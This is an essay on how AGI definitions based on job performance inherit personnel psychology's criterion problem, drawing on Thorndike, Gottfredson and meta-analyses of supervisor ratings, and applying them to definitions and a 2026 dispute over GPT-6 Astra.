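# Why AGI definitions based on replacing human workers inherit the criterion problem of personnel psychology

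## What a criterion is and why job performance is hard to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work, not only at narrow tasks. Many definitions of AGI require an AI that can do human jobs, or most economically valuable work, at least as well as people do.

Applying such a job-equivalence definition requires measuring how well people do a job and how well the AI does it. Employers have wanted to measure workers' performance for more than a century, but personnel psychology, the branch of psychology that helps them choose and assess workers, has never found a fully satisfactory way to do it. Personnel psychologists call this difficulty the criterion problem, and it first came up in work on hiring tests. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, counted it among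 the most important and most difficult problems in personnel research.

### Predictors and criteria

An employer choosing among applicants wants to know who will do the job well. The employer can't observe this before hiring them, so they rely on something available at the time, such as a test score or an interview. Psychologists call this a predictor. They later check it against a criterion, which is a measure of job success.

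Suppose an insurance company gives 200 sales recruits a reasoning test, hires them all whatever their scores, and locks the scores away. Two years later it adds up the premiums each recruit has sold and calculates the correlation between test scores and sales. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Zero would mean the scores were no help in predicting sales, while 0.4 would mean that high scorers clearly tended to sell more, with many exceptions. If the company gets 0.4, it will probably start using the test to decide whom to hire.

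If premiums sold are a poor measure of success in the job, the company has learned only how well its test predicts a poor measure. It can't detect this from the calculation, because the formula treats both columns of numbers alike. For this reason, Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who worked on the selection of American aircrew in the Second World War, treated the criterion as central to the work. Thorndike (1947) wrote in *Problems and Techniques* that other research "can be only as good as that criterion". He added that the same problem applied to training, since his colleagues could not compare two ways of training a pilot until they had agreed on what a well-trained pilot does.

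### The ultimate criterion and the actual criterion

Thorndike also supplied the terms the field still uses, first in that wartime report and then in the textbook he based on it, *Personnel Selection* (1949). The ultimate criterion is everything that makes up success in a job over the long run. His first example was the bombardier, who should drop every bomb precisely on the target in combat. But he added that a bombardier also had to fire a gun, and a gunner had to help the rest of the crew identify targets. He thought a complete ultimate criterion would nearly always have many parts.

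The ultimate criterion for an insurance salesperson would have many parts. A successful salesperson sells policies, but also tells customers when a cheaper policy would do, explains what the policy excludes, fills in the forms correctly, keeps clients for decades, helps new colleagues, and does nothing that leads to a lawsuit years later. Nobody has records of all this. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*, Brown quotes Thorndike's description of the ultimate criterion as "very complex and never completely accessible".

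According to Thorndike, people who know the job have to decide what belongs in a criterion by reasoning about what the job is for, because no higher measure exists to check their answer against. Sometimes they agree quickly, and sometimes, he wrote, the process takes "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching".

The actual criterion is the measure people use in practice. For the salesperson, it might be first-year sales or a manager's rating. Thorndike sorted such measures by how soon they become available. An immediate criterion, such as passing the licensing examination, comes first, and intermediate criteria come later, in advanced training or on the job. He counted even a superior officer's rating of a pilot in a combat theatre as intermediate rather than ultimate, because the air force cared about how the pilot flew in combat, not what the officer thought of it.

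### Deficiency and contamination

An actual criterion is a good measure when it overlaps almost completely with the ultimate criterion. Psychologists call this overlap relevance. Brown defines it as the percentage of the variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for, where variance is a statistical measure of how much people differ from one another.

The actual criterion, which is the measure used to represent job success, can differ from job success in two ways. Criterion deficiency is the part of job success that the measure leaves out. Criterion contamination is anything that affects the measure but isn't part of job success. In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists had insisted on checking their tests but put little effort into constructing the criteria they checked them against. They set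 out to classify what can go wrong with those criteria.

Sales volume has both faults. Suppose two salespeople each sell a million dollars of insurance premiums in a year, one by selling families the cover they need and the other by talking pensioners into policies they will cancel by spring. Sales volume is deficient because it is the same for both, even though only one gave honest advice. It is also contaminated because it depends on where a salesperson works. Someone in a prosperous suburb with no competitor nearby will sell more than an equally good salesperson in a town whose main factory has just closed.

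The person rating performance can also contaminate the criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from SIOP, the American professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee did brilliantly on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions at work. The rating now partly reflects the test score, which inflates the correlation the company later finds between the two. To prevent this, the early employment psychologists Walter Bingham and Max Freyd advised in *Procedures in Employment Psychology* (1926) that raters should not know which tests were under study.

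SIOP's list, adapted from Brogden and Taylor, also includes scale unit bias and criterion distortion. Scale unit bias means that equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in performance. For example, a salesperson who goes from selling no policies a month to five has probably improved more than one who goes from forty to forty-five. Criterion distortion means combining good measures with the wrong weights, as when a company scores salespeople on sales and customer complaints but gives complaints so little weight that they never change the ranking.

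A single measure is often both deficient and contaminated. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates this with grades in military training courses. Those grades were based largely on written tests, so verbal ability probably counted for more in them than it did on the job, and they could leave out equipment handling that the job might require. The licensing examination for insurance salespeople would be open to the same two objections.

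Deficiency is harder to notice than contamination. A company that worries about territory can look up household incomes and adjust its sales figures. But deficiency, as Brown points out, also includes the parts of the job that nobody thought of when designing the measure, and those don't appear in the data. Correcting deficiency can also add contamination. The company might add complaints to its sales figures to capture honesty, but customers in some districts complain more readily than those in others.

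### Why a reliable measure can still be the wrong one

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. Classical test theory, which Gottfredson follows, defines it as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between individuals rather than from measurement error.

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

The term "true score" misleads many readers because it means the stable part of whatever a measure picks up, which may or may not be what anyone wanted to know. Validity concerns whether the conclusions people draw from a score are sound. For a criterion, Gottfredson splits this question into two steps. The first is to find out which kind of performance the measure captures, and the second is to find out whether that kind of performance serves the organisation's goal in measuring it.

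Some invented figures for the insurance company illustrate the difference. Suppose 30 percent of the variance in annual sales comes from selling skill, 50 percent from territory and 20 percent from luck, and the three are unrelated. If skill and territory stay the same from year to year while luck varies independently, one year's sales will correlate 0.80 with the next year's. Sales are therefore a reliable measure, but most of that consistency comes from territory, which is contamination. Sales share only 30 percent of their variance with selling skill, a correlation of about 0.55. If selling skill makes up only half of the ultimate criterion, and honest advice and the care of existing clients make up the rest, the overlap between sales and the ultimate criterion falls to 15 percent.

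The problem gets worse when the company uses these sales figures to check a test. Suppose it sends its best-spoken recruits to the wealthy districts, so that scores on a vocabulary test correlate 0.6 with territory and not at all with skill, honesty or anything else that matters. The test will then correlate about 0.42 with sales and look useful for hiring, even though it is worthless. In Thorndike's military example, a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school well and still be "entirely useless in selecting good combat gunners".

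He drew from it an order of priorities that newcomers tend to find surprising. Relevance comes first. Reliability has to be above zero, since a measure that is pure noise cannot correlate with anything, but beyond that he called high reliability convenient and not critically important. The reason lies in what each fault does to the results. Random error in the criterion only weakens a correlation, and by a known amount:

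observed correlation = correlation with the true score × √(reliability of the criterion)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.64, the company will observe a correlation of 0.40. It can correct for this loss and study more people to make the estimate more precise. But studying more people does not make up for a criterion's lack of relevance. With 20,000 recruits, the company would only become very sure of the 0.42 correlation between vocabulary and sales.

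This ranking suits research on large groups. Gottfredson says it does not suit decisions about individuals, because an employer who bases promotions or pay on an unreliable measure rewards measurement error more often than necessary, and workers will resent it.

Thorndike's remaining requirement was freedom from bias, meaning that different groups should be held to the same standard. Flying schools differed in how readily they failed students. If strict and lenient schools received similar students, this difference only added noise to a study of a selection test. But if one school used a new training method and another used the old one, the difference in strictness would look exactly like a difference between the methods. Similarly, an insurance company that tries a sales course in one branch and compares it with another branch can't separate the effect of the course from other differences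 between the branches, however much data it collects from those two.

### A short history of the problem

At first the criterion did not seem to be a problem. Early in the twentieth century, employers came to psychologists with high accident rates and workers who left within months, and according to Gottfredson, it was obvious in such cases what needed to be reduced. Employers lacked predictors. Psychologists supplied many tests, but during the 1920s they found that the tests mostly failed to identify the better workers. Bingham and a colleague reported a negative correlation between intelligence scores and success among executives.

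When test scores did not match measures of success, often nobody could say whether the tests or the measures were at fault. Bingham and Freyd describe a company with a national business that gave a battery of tests to its salesmen at a series of sales conventions, planning to compare the scores with the auditor's record of commissions. Only after the testing did the investigators find that commissions were an unfair measure, because territories differed greatly and the company had no adequate basis for setting quotas. They turned to ratings, but the branch managers and the executives at head office disagreed about which salesmen were valuable. The only measure left was length of service, which the executives did not think much of. The investigators abandoned the study because they had no sound criterion to compare the scores with.

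During the Second World War, the Army Air Forces sent 1,311 men, a representative sample of applicants, into pilot training with no aptitude requirement, to see how well its test battery predicted who would pass. According to the National Research Council committee, every man in the lowest of the nine score bands failed, against 23.9 percent in the highest. This was a very strong result by the standards of the field. But success in training was only an intermediate criterion, and Captain John Jenkins of the Navy's aviation psychology programme wanted to know whether test scores also predicted performance in combat. His team asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men on whose wing they would gladly fly and two whom they would not want on theirs. The pilots named 4,325 men, and none of the earlier tests predicted the nominations to any marked degree.

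That result shows that predicting one criterion very well does not guarantee predicting another. Jenkins drew this lesson in his 1946 article "Validity for What?", writing that criteria are "neither given of God, nor just to be found lying around". The result does not prove that the tests failed to find good combat pilots. Nominations by comrades are an actual criterion too, with their own faults, and the men had already passed selection and training, which narrows the differences between them and lowers any correlation. Thorndike described the combat records that psychologists could get as incomplete and lacking in uniformity.

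The literature grew quickly after that, and part of it rejected the idea that each job has a single criterion to be discovered. Marvin Dunnette made the best-known attack in a short 1963 article, "A Note on the Criterion". He argued that the search for a single best measure of job success had led research astray, and that psychologists should study the aspects of success separately and find out what predicts each. In the insurance office, if a manager adds scores for sales and honesty, a dishonest agent who sells a lot may get the same total as an honest agent who sells little, though no manager would treat the two as interchangeable.

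In *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, Viswesvaran and Ones point out that the proposed aspects of performance correlate positively, so people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. This suggests that a general factor is common to all of them. Part of the correlation could come from raters who like an employee and mark everything up, but Viswesvaran and Ones hold that this cannot explain all of it. They also concede that researchers do not agree on what the general factor is. The correlation makes a single overall score less arbitrary than Dunnette's argument implies, but such a score still does not settle the cases that matter most to an employer, where someone is strong on one aspect and bad on another.

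Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed work on the problem since 1917. They found that most, if not all, of the field's founders had worked on it. They also saw researchers shift from prediction for its own sake towards asking what performance consists of, and increasingly recognize that different parties judge performance by competing values. They did not report a solution.

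### Why no single measure is the natural standard

Gottfredson attributes the failure of seventy-five years of work to the structure of the task. A company that doubts a predictor, such as a reasoning test, can check it against workers' later success, but there is no further standard against which to check the criterion used to measure that success. If sales and ratings disagree, for example, the disagreement does not show which to believe. Gottfredson suggests asking a group of workers in the same job to propose measures of good performance, as a quick way to see how hard it is to agree.

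The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether courteous salespeople keep their clients longer, and partly about what the job is for. An insurer's shareholders, customers and regulator want different things from the person who sells the policies, and that person may want something else. Bingham and Freyd noticed this among toolmakers, some of whom took professional pride in not having stayed long with any one firm. These men valued all-round versatility, while their employer wanted skill at making the particular tools it needed on the machines it had. Using length of service to rank the same men would have produced opposite orders depending on whose idea of success one adopted.

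Gottfredson recommends asking "criteria for what?". An organisation has to decide whether it cares about initiative or following procedure, individual work or teamwork, the average standard of the work or how much of it falls below an acceptable limit. An insurer that fears lawsuits and one that is competing for market share could rightly choose different measures for the same job. She writes that the choice is ultimately "a matter of economic judgment and social values".

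Some measures are still better than others, because once the goal is fixed, evidence can show that a measure misses it. But even a fixed goal can be measured in many ways. In the 1980s, the American armed forces developed at least sixteen types of measure for just one thing, the technical proficiency of their personnel. Gottfredson expected these to capture somewhat different facets of performance, however carefully their designers worked. The purpose of measuring can also change the scores. She cites a finding that when people score the same measure once for research and again for official appraisals, the two sets of scores sometimes do not correlate at all.

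Psychologists have tried three broad kinds of measure. The first is judgement, in which a supervisor, colleague or customer rates the worker. The second is the output record, such as units produced, policies sold, errors, accidents or days absent. The third is the work sample, in which the worker carries out a standard piece of the job while an examiner scores it. For the insurance salesperson, that could be an hour with an actor who plays a customer and gives everyone tested the same household accounts and awkward questions.

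## Which AGI definitions rest on human jobs, and how the problem carries over

Some of the oldest definitions of AGI refer to work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, traces one to 1997 in its briefing *AGI*. That year Mark Gubrud, writing about international security, described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later authors tied AGI more closely to employment, and a few proposed tests.

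### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage in which he suggested measuring progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". His examples included receptionist, dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He took them from America's Job Bank, which *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) describes as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and asked them what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things.

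Nilsson later loosened the requirement. According to *What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he decided that a system needed only "the capability to automate" the jobs, whether or not any employer had done so. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did.

The difficult word in his test is "acceptably", because a restaurant owner, a diner and a health inspector may accept different standards of dishwashing. MIRI suggests settling such questions by agreeing on a list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. People could run such a test, but a licensing exam is only an immediate criterion. It does not measure how someone drives on ice at the end of a long shift or how many crashes they have in twenty years.

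### OpenAI's Charter

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is higher than Nilsson's because the AI has to do better than people, but it covers a smaller range of work. How much smaller depends on how work is measured. An AI that outperformed people at every office job but no other might meet the definition if work were measured by wages, but not if it were measured by number of workers.

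OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. METR's own definition is an AI that does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that take months. Few other definitions include a length of time.

### Definitions for forecasters

People who ask experts to forecast AGI need more exact wording, since the answers mean little if each expert has a different event in mind. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that they could do the same for every occupation. For both milestones, respondents had to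 ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance on a jury, and consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it.

The combined forecasts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. This gap is surprising because a job seems to consist of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had also found gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that a framing effect or other differences between the questions may be responsible. For example, respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon, before full automation of labour. Some may also have felt that a job contains more than its separate tasks, but the survey can't confirm this.

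Both milestones require machines to be better as well as cheaper. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), from the research group behind the surveys, describes an AI that puts all hairdressers out of work by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. That AI would not meet the definition. The exception for jurors is also hard to apply to other jobs. Some diners prefer a human waiter, for example, and someone has to decide whether to ignore that preference or treat being human as part of what a waiter provides.

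The most detailed wording is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system is compared with human performance in 2025. It must do better on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it happens. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, expected it in 2047.

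The panellists were forecasting whether more than half of the panel would vote that AGI exists under this definition, so each voter would have to decide what it means to outperform a 90th-percentile lawyer. In a footnote, the institute describes the milestone differently, as the year when AI beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

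### Ng's Turing-AGI test

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) goes further in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* by describing a test procedure. A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional. The subject works through a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it "can carry out the work task as well as a skilled human".

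Ng keeps the work secret until the test begins because he thinks developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test sets. Secrecy prevents this tuning, but the judge still has to decide which of two operators handled the calls better. One may finish calls faster while the other solves more of the callers' problems.

The table compares the definitions on five points. "Open" means that the wording leaves the matter to whoever applies it.

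| Definition | Which jobs | Which human | What counts as performance | Period | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | Jobs people ordinarily do | Open | "Acceptably" doing the job | Open | Open |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | "Most economically valuable work" | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | "Human workers", otherwise open | Cost; quality is open | Open | Open |
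| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | "Human workers", otherwise open | Cost; quality is open | Open | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute milestone (2026) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | A limit on cost; quality is open | Open | Majority of the panel |
| Turing-AGI test (2026) | Whatever remote work the judge chooses | "A skilled human" | Open | Several days | The judge |

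The newer definitions are more precise about the human and the judge, but none specifies how to measure the quality of the work. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such gaps hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine the verdict. A phrase like "better than the average human" leaves at least three of them unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

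### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the gaps became a subject of public argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

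Brockman stressed that Astra can operate a computer, working through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. He also pointed to its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, saw meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The score depended heavily on the software around the model. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* gives 62.7 percent with the foundation's software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's, which improved the model's memory. Fast computer work is useful in many jobs, but neither that speed nor the benchmark score shows whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

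Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, then posted that "AGI has arrived". The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). That incentive is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make Huang wrong.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the Charter's wording contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She also questioned the phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She concluded that no definition or measure was stable enough to support the claim. Her objection to the Charter closely resembles Gottfredson's point that the choice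 of a criterion depends partly on social values.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expected Astra to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would count against an AI that is supposed to match every human ability, but under the Charter they would matter only if those things were part of economically valuable work. Walsh and Brockman could therefore both be right by their own standards. Forrester, a consultancy, agreed that AGI had arrived, but by its own 2025 definition, which is based on learning skills, collaborating and building tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

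Aguilera Briones had already found the same pattern more systematically, by checking a strong claim that AGI had arrived against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under one family and failed under three. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was substituting for labour. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the scores are one person's judgements, but they illustrate how people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

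### The inheritance argument

Even if the parties had agreed on the Charter's wording, they would still have had to measure performance at work to settle their dispute. The argument that job-equivalence definitions inherit the criterion problem has five steps.

1. A job-equivalence definition compares how well an AI performs in jobs with how well people do.
2. Nobody observes the whole of anyone's performance in a job, which would be the ultimate criterion.
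3. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to use an actual criterion, such as a rating, a sales figure or a score on an occupational benchmark like GDPval or the Remote Labor Index.
4. Actual criteria have known faults, namely deficiency and contamination.
5. A verdict on whether an AI meets the definition can therefore be wrong because of those faults.

The steps imply that a verdict on an AI needs evidence about the measure as well as a score. They do not imply that every verdict is wrong, and they leave open how good the AI itself is. An AI could be better than every insurance agent in the country without anyone having shown it, just as an excellent agent can work for years in a poor territory without anyone noticing.

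Step 2 still applies to AI, even though an insurer can store every message that an AI agent sends, while it knows little about what a human agent says in a customer's kitchen. A complete record of conversations doesn't show whether a customer needed a different policy, so someone has to judge that. It also doesn't show whether the cover will be adequate if the house floods in fifteen years, which the insurer can only learn by waiting.

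Step 5 also needs a qualification, because some faults in a measure cancel out when an AI is compared with a human. If an AI and a human agent sell in the same town, a factory closure lowers both their sales, and the difference between their sales may still be informative. Other faults affect only one side, as with Thorndike's strict and lenient flying schools. For example, graders who are impressed by neat formatting could favour the AI. Deficiency cancels out only if the AI and the human do equally well on whatever the measure leaves out.

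Doing one part of a job well is weaker evidence of ability at the rest for an AI than for a person. Viswesvaran and Ones found that different aspects of people's job performance correlate positively, so a manager who sees only an employee's sales learns a little about the rest of their work. We cannot assume that the same correlations hold for an AI. MIRI argues that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have thought a driverless car would indicate AGI, because driving in traffic appears to demand so much. Google's engineers managed it partly by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand. A deficient measure can therefore be more misleading about an AI than about a job applicant.

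### Whether a threshold is easier to measure

One objection is that personnel psychologists have an unusually hard task. They mostly study people who already hold the same job and have passed the same selection and training. Such people differ little, so small measurement errors change their ranking. Establishing AGI only requires showing that the AI performs above a threshold, without ranking anyone.

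Reliability is the variance in true performance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of measurement error, so the same measure is more reliable in a more varied group. Suppose that true performance among an insurer's agents has a variance of 1, and measurement error also has a variance of 1. Reliability is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. If the insurer uses the same measure on a group ranging from very poor chatbots to excellent agents, whose true performance has a variance of 9, reliability rises to 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. Low reliabilities from personnel research therefore do not carry over directly to comparisons in which the AI and the people perform at very different levels.

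But the threshold is usually a person's performance, which someone also has to measure. To apply the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, an evaluator has to find the 90th-percentile employee in each occupation, which requires distinguishing between employees who perform similarly. If the performance measure has a reliability of 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, employees measured at the 90th percentile have true scores that average only about the 82nd percentile. An AI that just beats a typical employee in this group has therefore met a lower standard than the definition sets.

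Nilsson's test avoids the ranking because the AI only has to do the work acceptably. The test therefore needs a minimum standard, and for most jobs it needs several. An insurer, for example, may tolerate mediocre sales but not forged signatures. A threshold makes random error less of a problem, but the evaluator still has to decide what to measure and how much is enough.

### When a large lead is enough

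Another objection is that the measures' faults don't matter if AI's lead over human workers is large enough. For example, one can show with a simple criterion that a calculator is better than a clerk at long division.

Random error can't plausibly explain a large enough lead. Suppose graders mark an AI and a professional on 100 tasks, and the AI leads by 20 points on average. If the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20 ÷ √100, or 2 points. The lead is ten times that, too large to put down to luck. Contamination may not explain a large lead either, if someone can establish the most it could add to the AI's score. If neat formatting adds at most 8 points, the AI still leads by at least 12.

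Deficiency is different, because a large lead on a deficient measure shows only a lead on what the measure covers. Suppose the measured part of a job has a weight of *w* in overall success and the omitted part has the rest:

overall lead = *w* × lead on the measured part − (1 − *w*) × shortfall on the omitted part

Suppose sales make up 40 percent of success as an insurance agent, and an AI beats the average agent on sales by two standard deviations, which would put it above about 98 percent of agents. A shortfall of 1.33 standard deviations on the other 60 percent, which includes advice and client care, would cancel that lead. If the lead on sales doubled, a shortfall of 2.67 would cancel it. An insurer that has measured only sales doesn't know whether the AI has such a shortfall or how large it is.

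The formula can also overrate the AI, because it lets strength in one part of the work make up for weakness in another, and some failures are disqualifying however good the rest of the work is. For example, an AI that misleads one customer in fifty will mislead ten times as many people if it sells ten times as many policies.

AI researchers have made this mistake before. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Computers later beat the best human players, but that success did not extend to intellectual work in general.

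The large-lead objection succeeds when the measure covers nearly all of the work, or when other evidence limits how badly the AI can do on the rest. The lead must also be larger than any plausible contamination, and the AI must not have a disqualifying failure in the unmeasured work. Copying figures from paper forms into a database nearly meets these conditions, because speed and accuracy are most of the job and a checker can compare every entry with the original. If speed and accuracy make up 90 percent of success, an AI that leads by two standard deviations on them would still be ahead overall unless it fell short by 18 standard deviations on the rest.

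When a milestone covers every task or occupation, it is easier to show that an AI has not reached it than to show that it has, because one clear failure at an essential part of one job is enough. To show that the AI has reached the milestone, an evaluator needs adequate measures for all of the jobs, including those where success is harder to measure, as it is for an insurance agent compared with a data-entry clerk.

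## Supervisor ratings and how far raters agree

When no record shows how well someone does a job, employers usually ask that person's boss. An insurer can count an agent's sales, but it relies heavily on the branch manager's opinion to judge whether the agent gives honest advice and looks after existing clients. Researchers also rely on supervisors, whose ratings are the most common measure of job performance in the research literature, according to Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*. If an insurer required an AI agent to be as good as its well-rated human agents, managers' opinions would set the standard.

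### How a supervisor arrives at a rating

Suppose a branch manager rates twelve agents in December from 1 to 5 on product knowledge, honesty, client care and overall performance. The manager has sat in on perhaps three of each agent's client meetings, and the agents knew the manager was watching. The manager remembers some parts of the year better than others, so a prize in November may outweigh a mishandled claim in February. To turn these memories into numbers, the manager also has to decide how honest an agent must be to deserve a 4.

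The manager may also have reasons to give a rating they don't believe. If a 3 would cost an agent the annual bonus, the manager may give a 4 to keep the agent from leaving or to avoid an argument. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, describe a group of theories in which raters' goals affect how they report what they have seen. If these theories are right, a manager can know exactly how good an agent is and still give an inaccurate rating.

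The best-known error in ratings is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone spreads to everything the rater has to judge. A manager who likes an agent's confident manner may also mark the agent up for product knowledge without having tested it. In 1920 Edward Thorndike, the father of Robert Thorndike, complained that raters could not judge a person's qualities separately. Another error, leniency, does no harm to comparisons within one manager's branch but distorts comparisons between branches, as it did between Robert Thorndike's flying schools. Raters are also inconsistent from day to day, because their mood changes or they can't decide between a 3 and a 4.

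### How closely two supervisors agree

Researchers have no higher standard to check a supervisor's rating against, so they ask a second supervisor who knows the same employees to rate them independently. The correlation between the two sets of scores is called the interrater reliability.

The correlation between two raters' marks differs from rater agreement, which is how often or how closely they give the same verdict. If one manager gives four agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the managers never give the same agent the same mark. Now suppose two managers each mark 90 percent of agents "satisfactory" and the rest "unsatisfactory", choosing at random. On average, they will give the same verdict on 82 percent of agents (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), with a correlation of zero.

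For many years the standard estimate of interrater reliability came from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996). This meta-analysis of 40 samples, with 14,650 employees in total, found an average correlation of 0.52 between supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.52 means that two supervisors will agree on which of two employees is better about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

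Supervisors agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with each other's. When they rated the same people twice, the two sets of ratings correlated 0.81 on average. Viswesvaran and colleagues found that this kind of consistency exceeded interrater reliability in every comparison they made. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from lasting differences between supervisors rather than from moods or slips, so asking the same supervisor again would do little to correct an opinion that other supervisors don't share.

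Newer estimates are higher than 0.52. In *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier researchers had often paired an employee's direct supervisor with someone more senior, who might see much less of the work. A low correlation between their ratings does not show that direct supervisors are unreliable. When Speer and colleagues kept only the studies in which both raters directly supervised the employee, they found an average interrater reliability of 0.65, though only 22 samples met this condition.

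Zhou and colleagues also arrived at 0.65, from 132 samples, by changing how much each study counts. In the 1996 meta-analysis, a single study by Hannah Rothstein supplied most of the employees and so largely determined the average. The newer method prevents this by weighting studies according to the real differences between them as well as their size. The two estimates of 0.65 may share some data, so they may not be fully independent, but they came from different criticisms of the old figure. At a correlation of 0.65, two supervisors comparing the same two employees would agree on which is better about 73 percent of the time.

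The average also combines jobs with different reliabilities. Zhou and colleagues found a reliability of 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others, and they advise against using a single overall figure. Their result does not explain the difference, but a manager's work may be harder to observe, or supervisors may disagree more about what good management is. Either reason would matter for job-equivalence definitions, since many of them include managers.

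Agreement also depends on what the employer will do with the ratings. Speer and colleagues found a reliability of 0.67 when supervisors rated people for research and 0.60 when they rated them as part of the organisation's normal operations. Some other pooled results show a much wider gap, with 0.61 for research and 0.45 for ratings that affect decisions such as pay. This fits the theories about motive, because a manager has little reason to raise a rating to protect an agent's bonus if only a researcher will read it.

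Disagreement shrinks when raters see the same work. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional estimate of about 0.80 from fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time in the same setting. Experts who grade an AI's deliverable similarly all read the same document. Supervisors seldom see the same work, since one may know a sales agent from client visits and another from the weekly sales meeting.

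### How much of a rating reflects the rater

When several people rate each employee, researchers can estimate how much of the variance in ratings comes from the employee and how much from the rater. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two data sets, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

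The ratings depended more on who gave them than on how well the manager performed. The individual rater's own tendencies accounted for 62 percent of the variance in the first set and 53 percent in the second. The manager's performance, both in general and on the particular aspect being rated, accounted for 21 and 25 percent, and random error for 11 and 18 percent.

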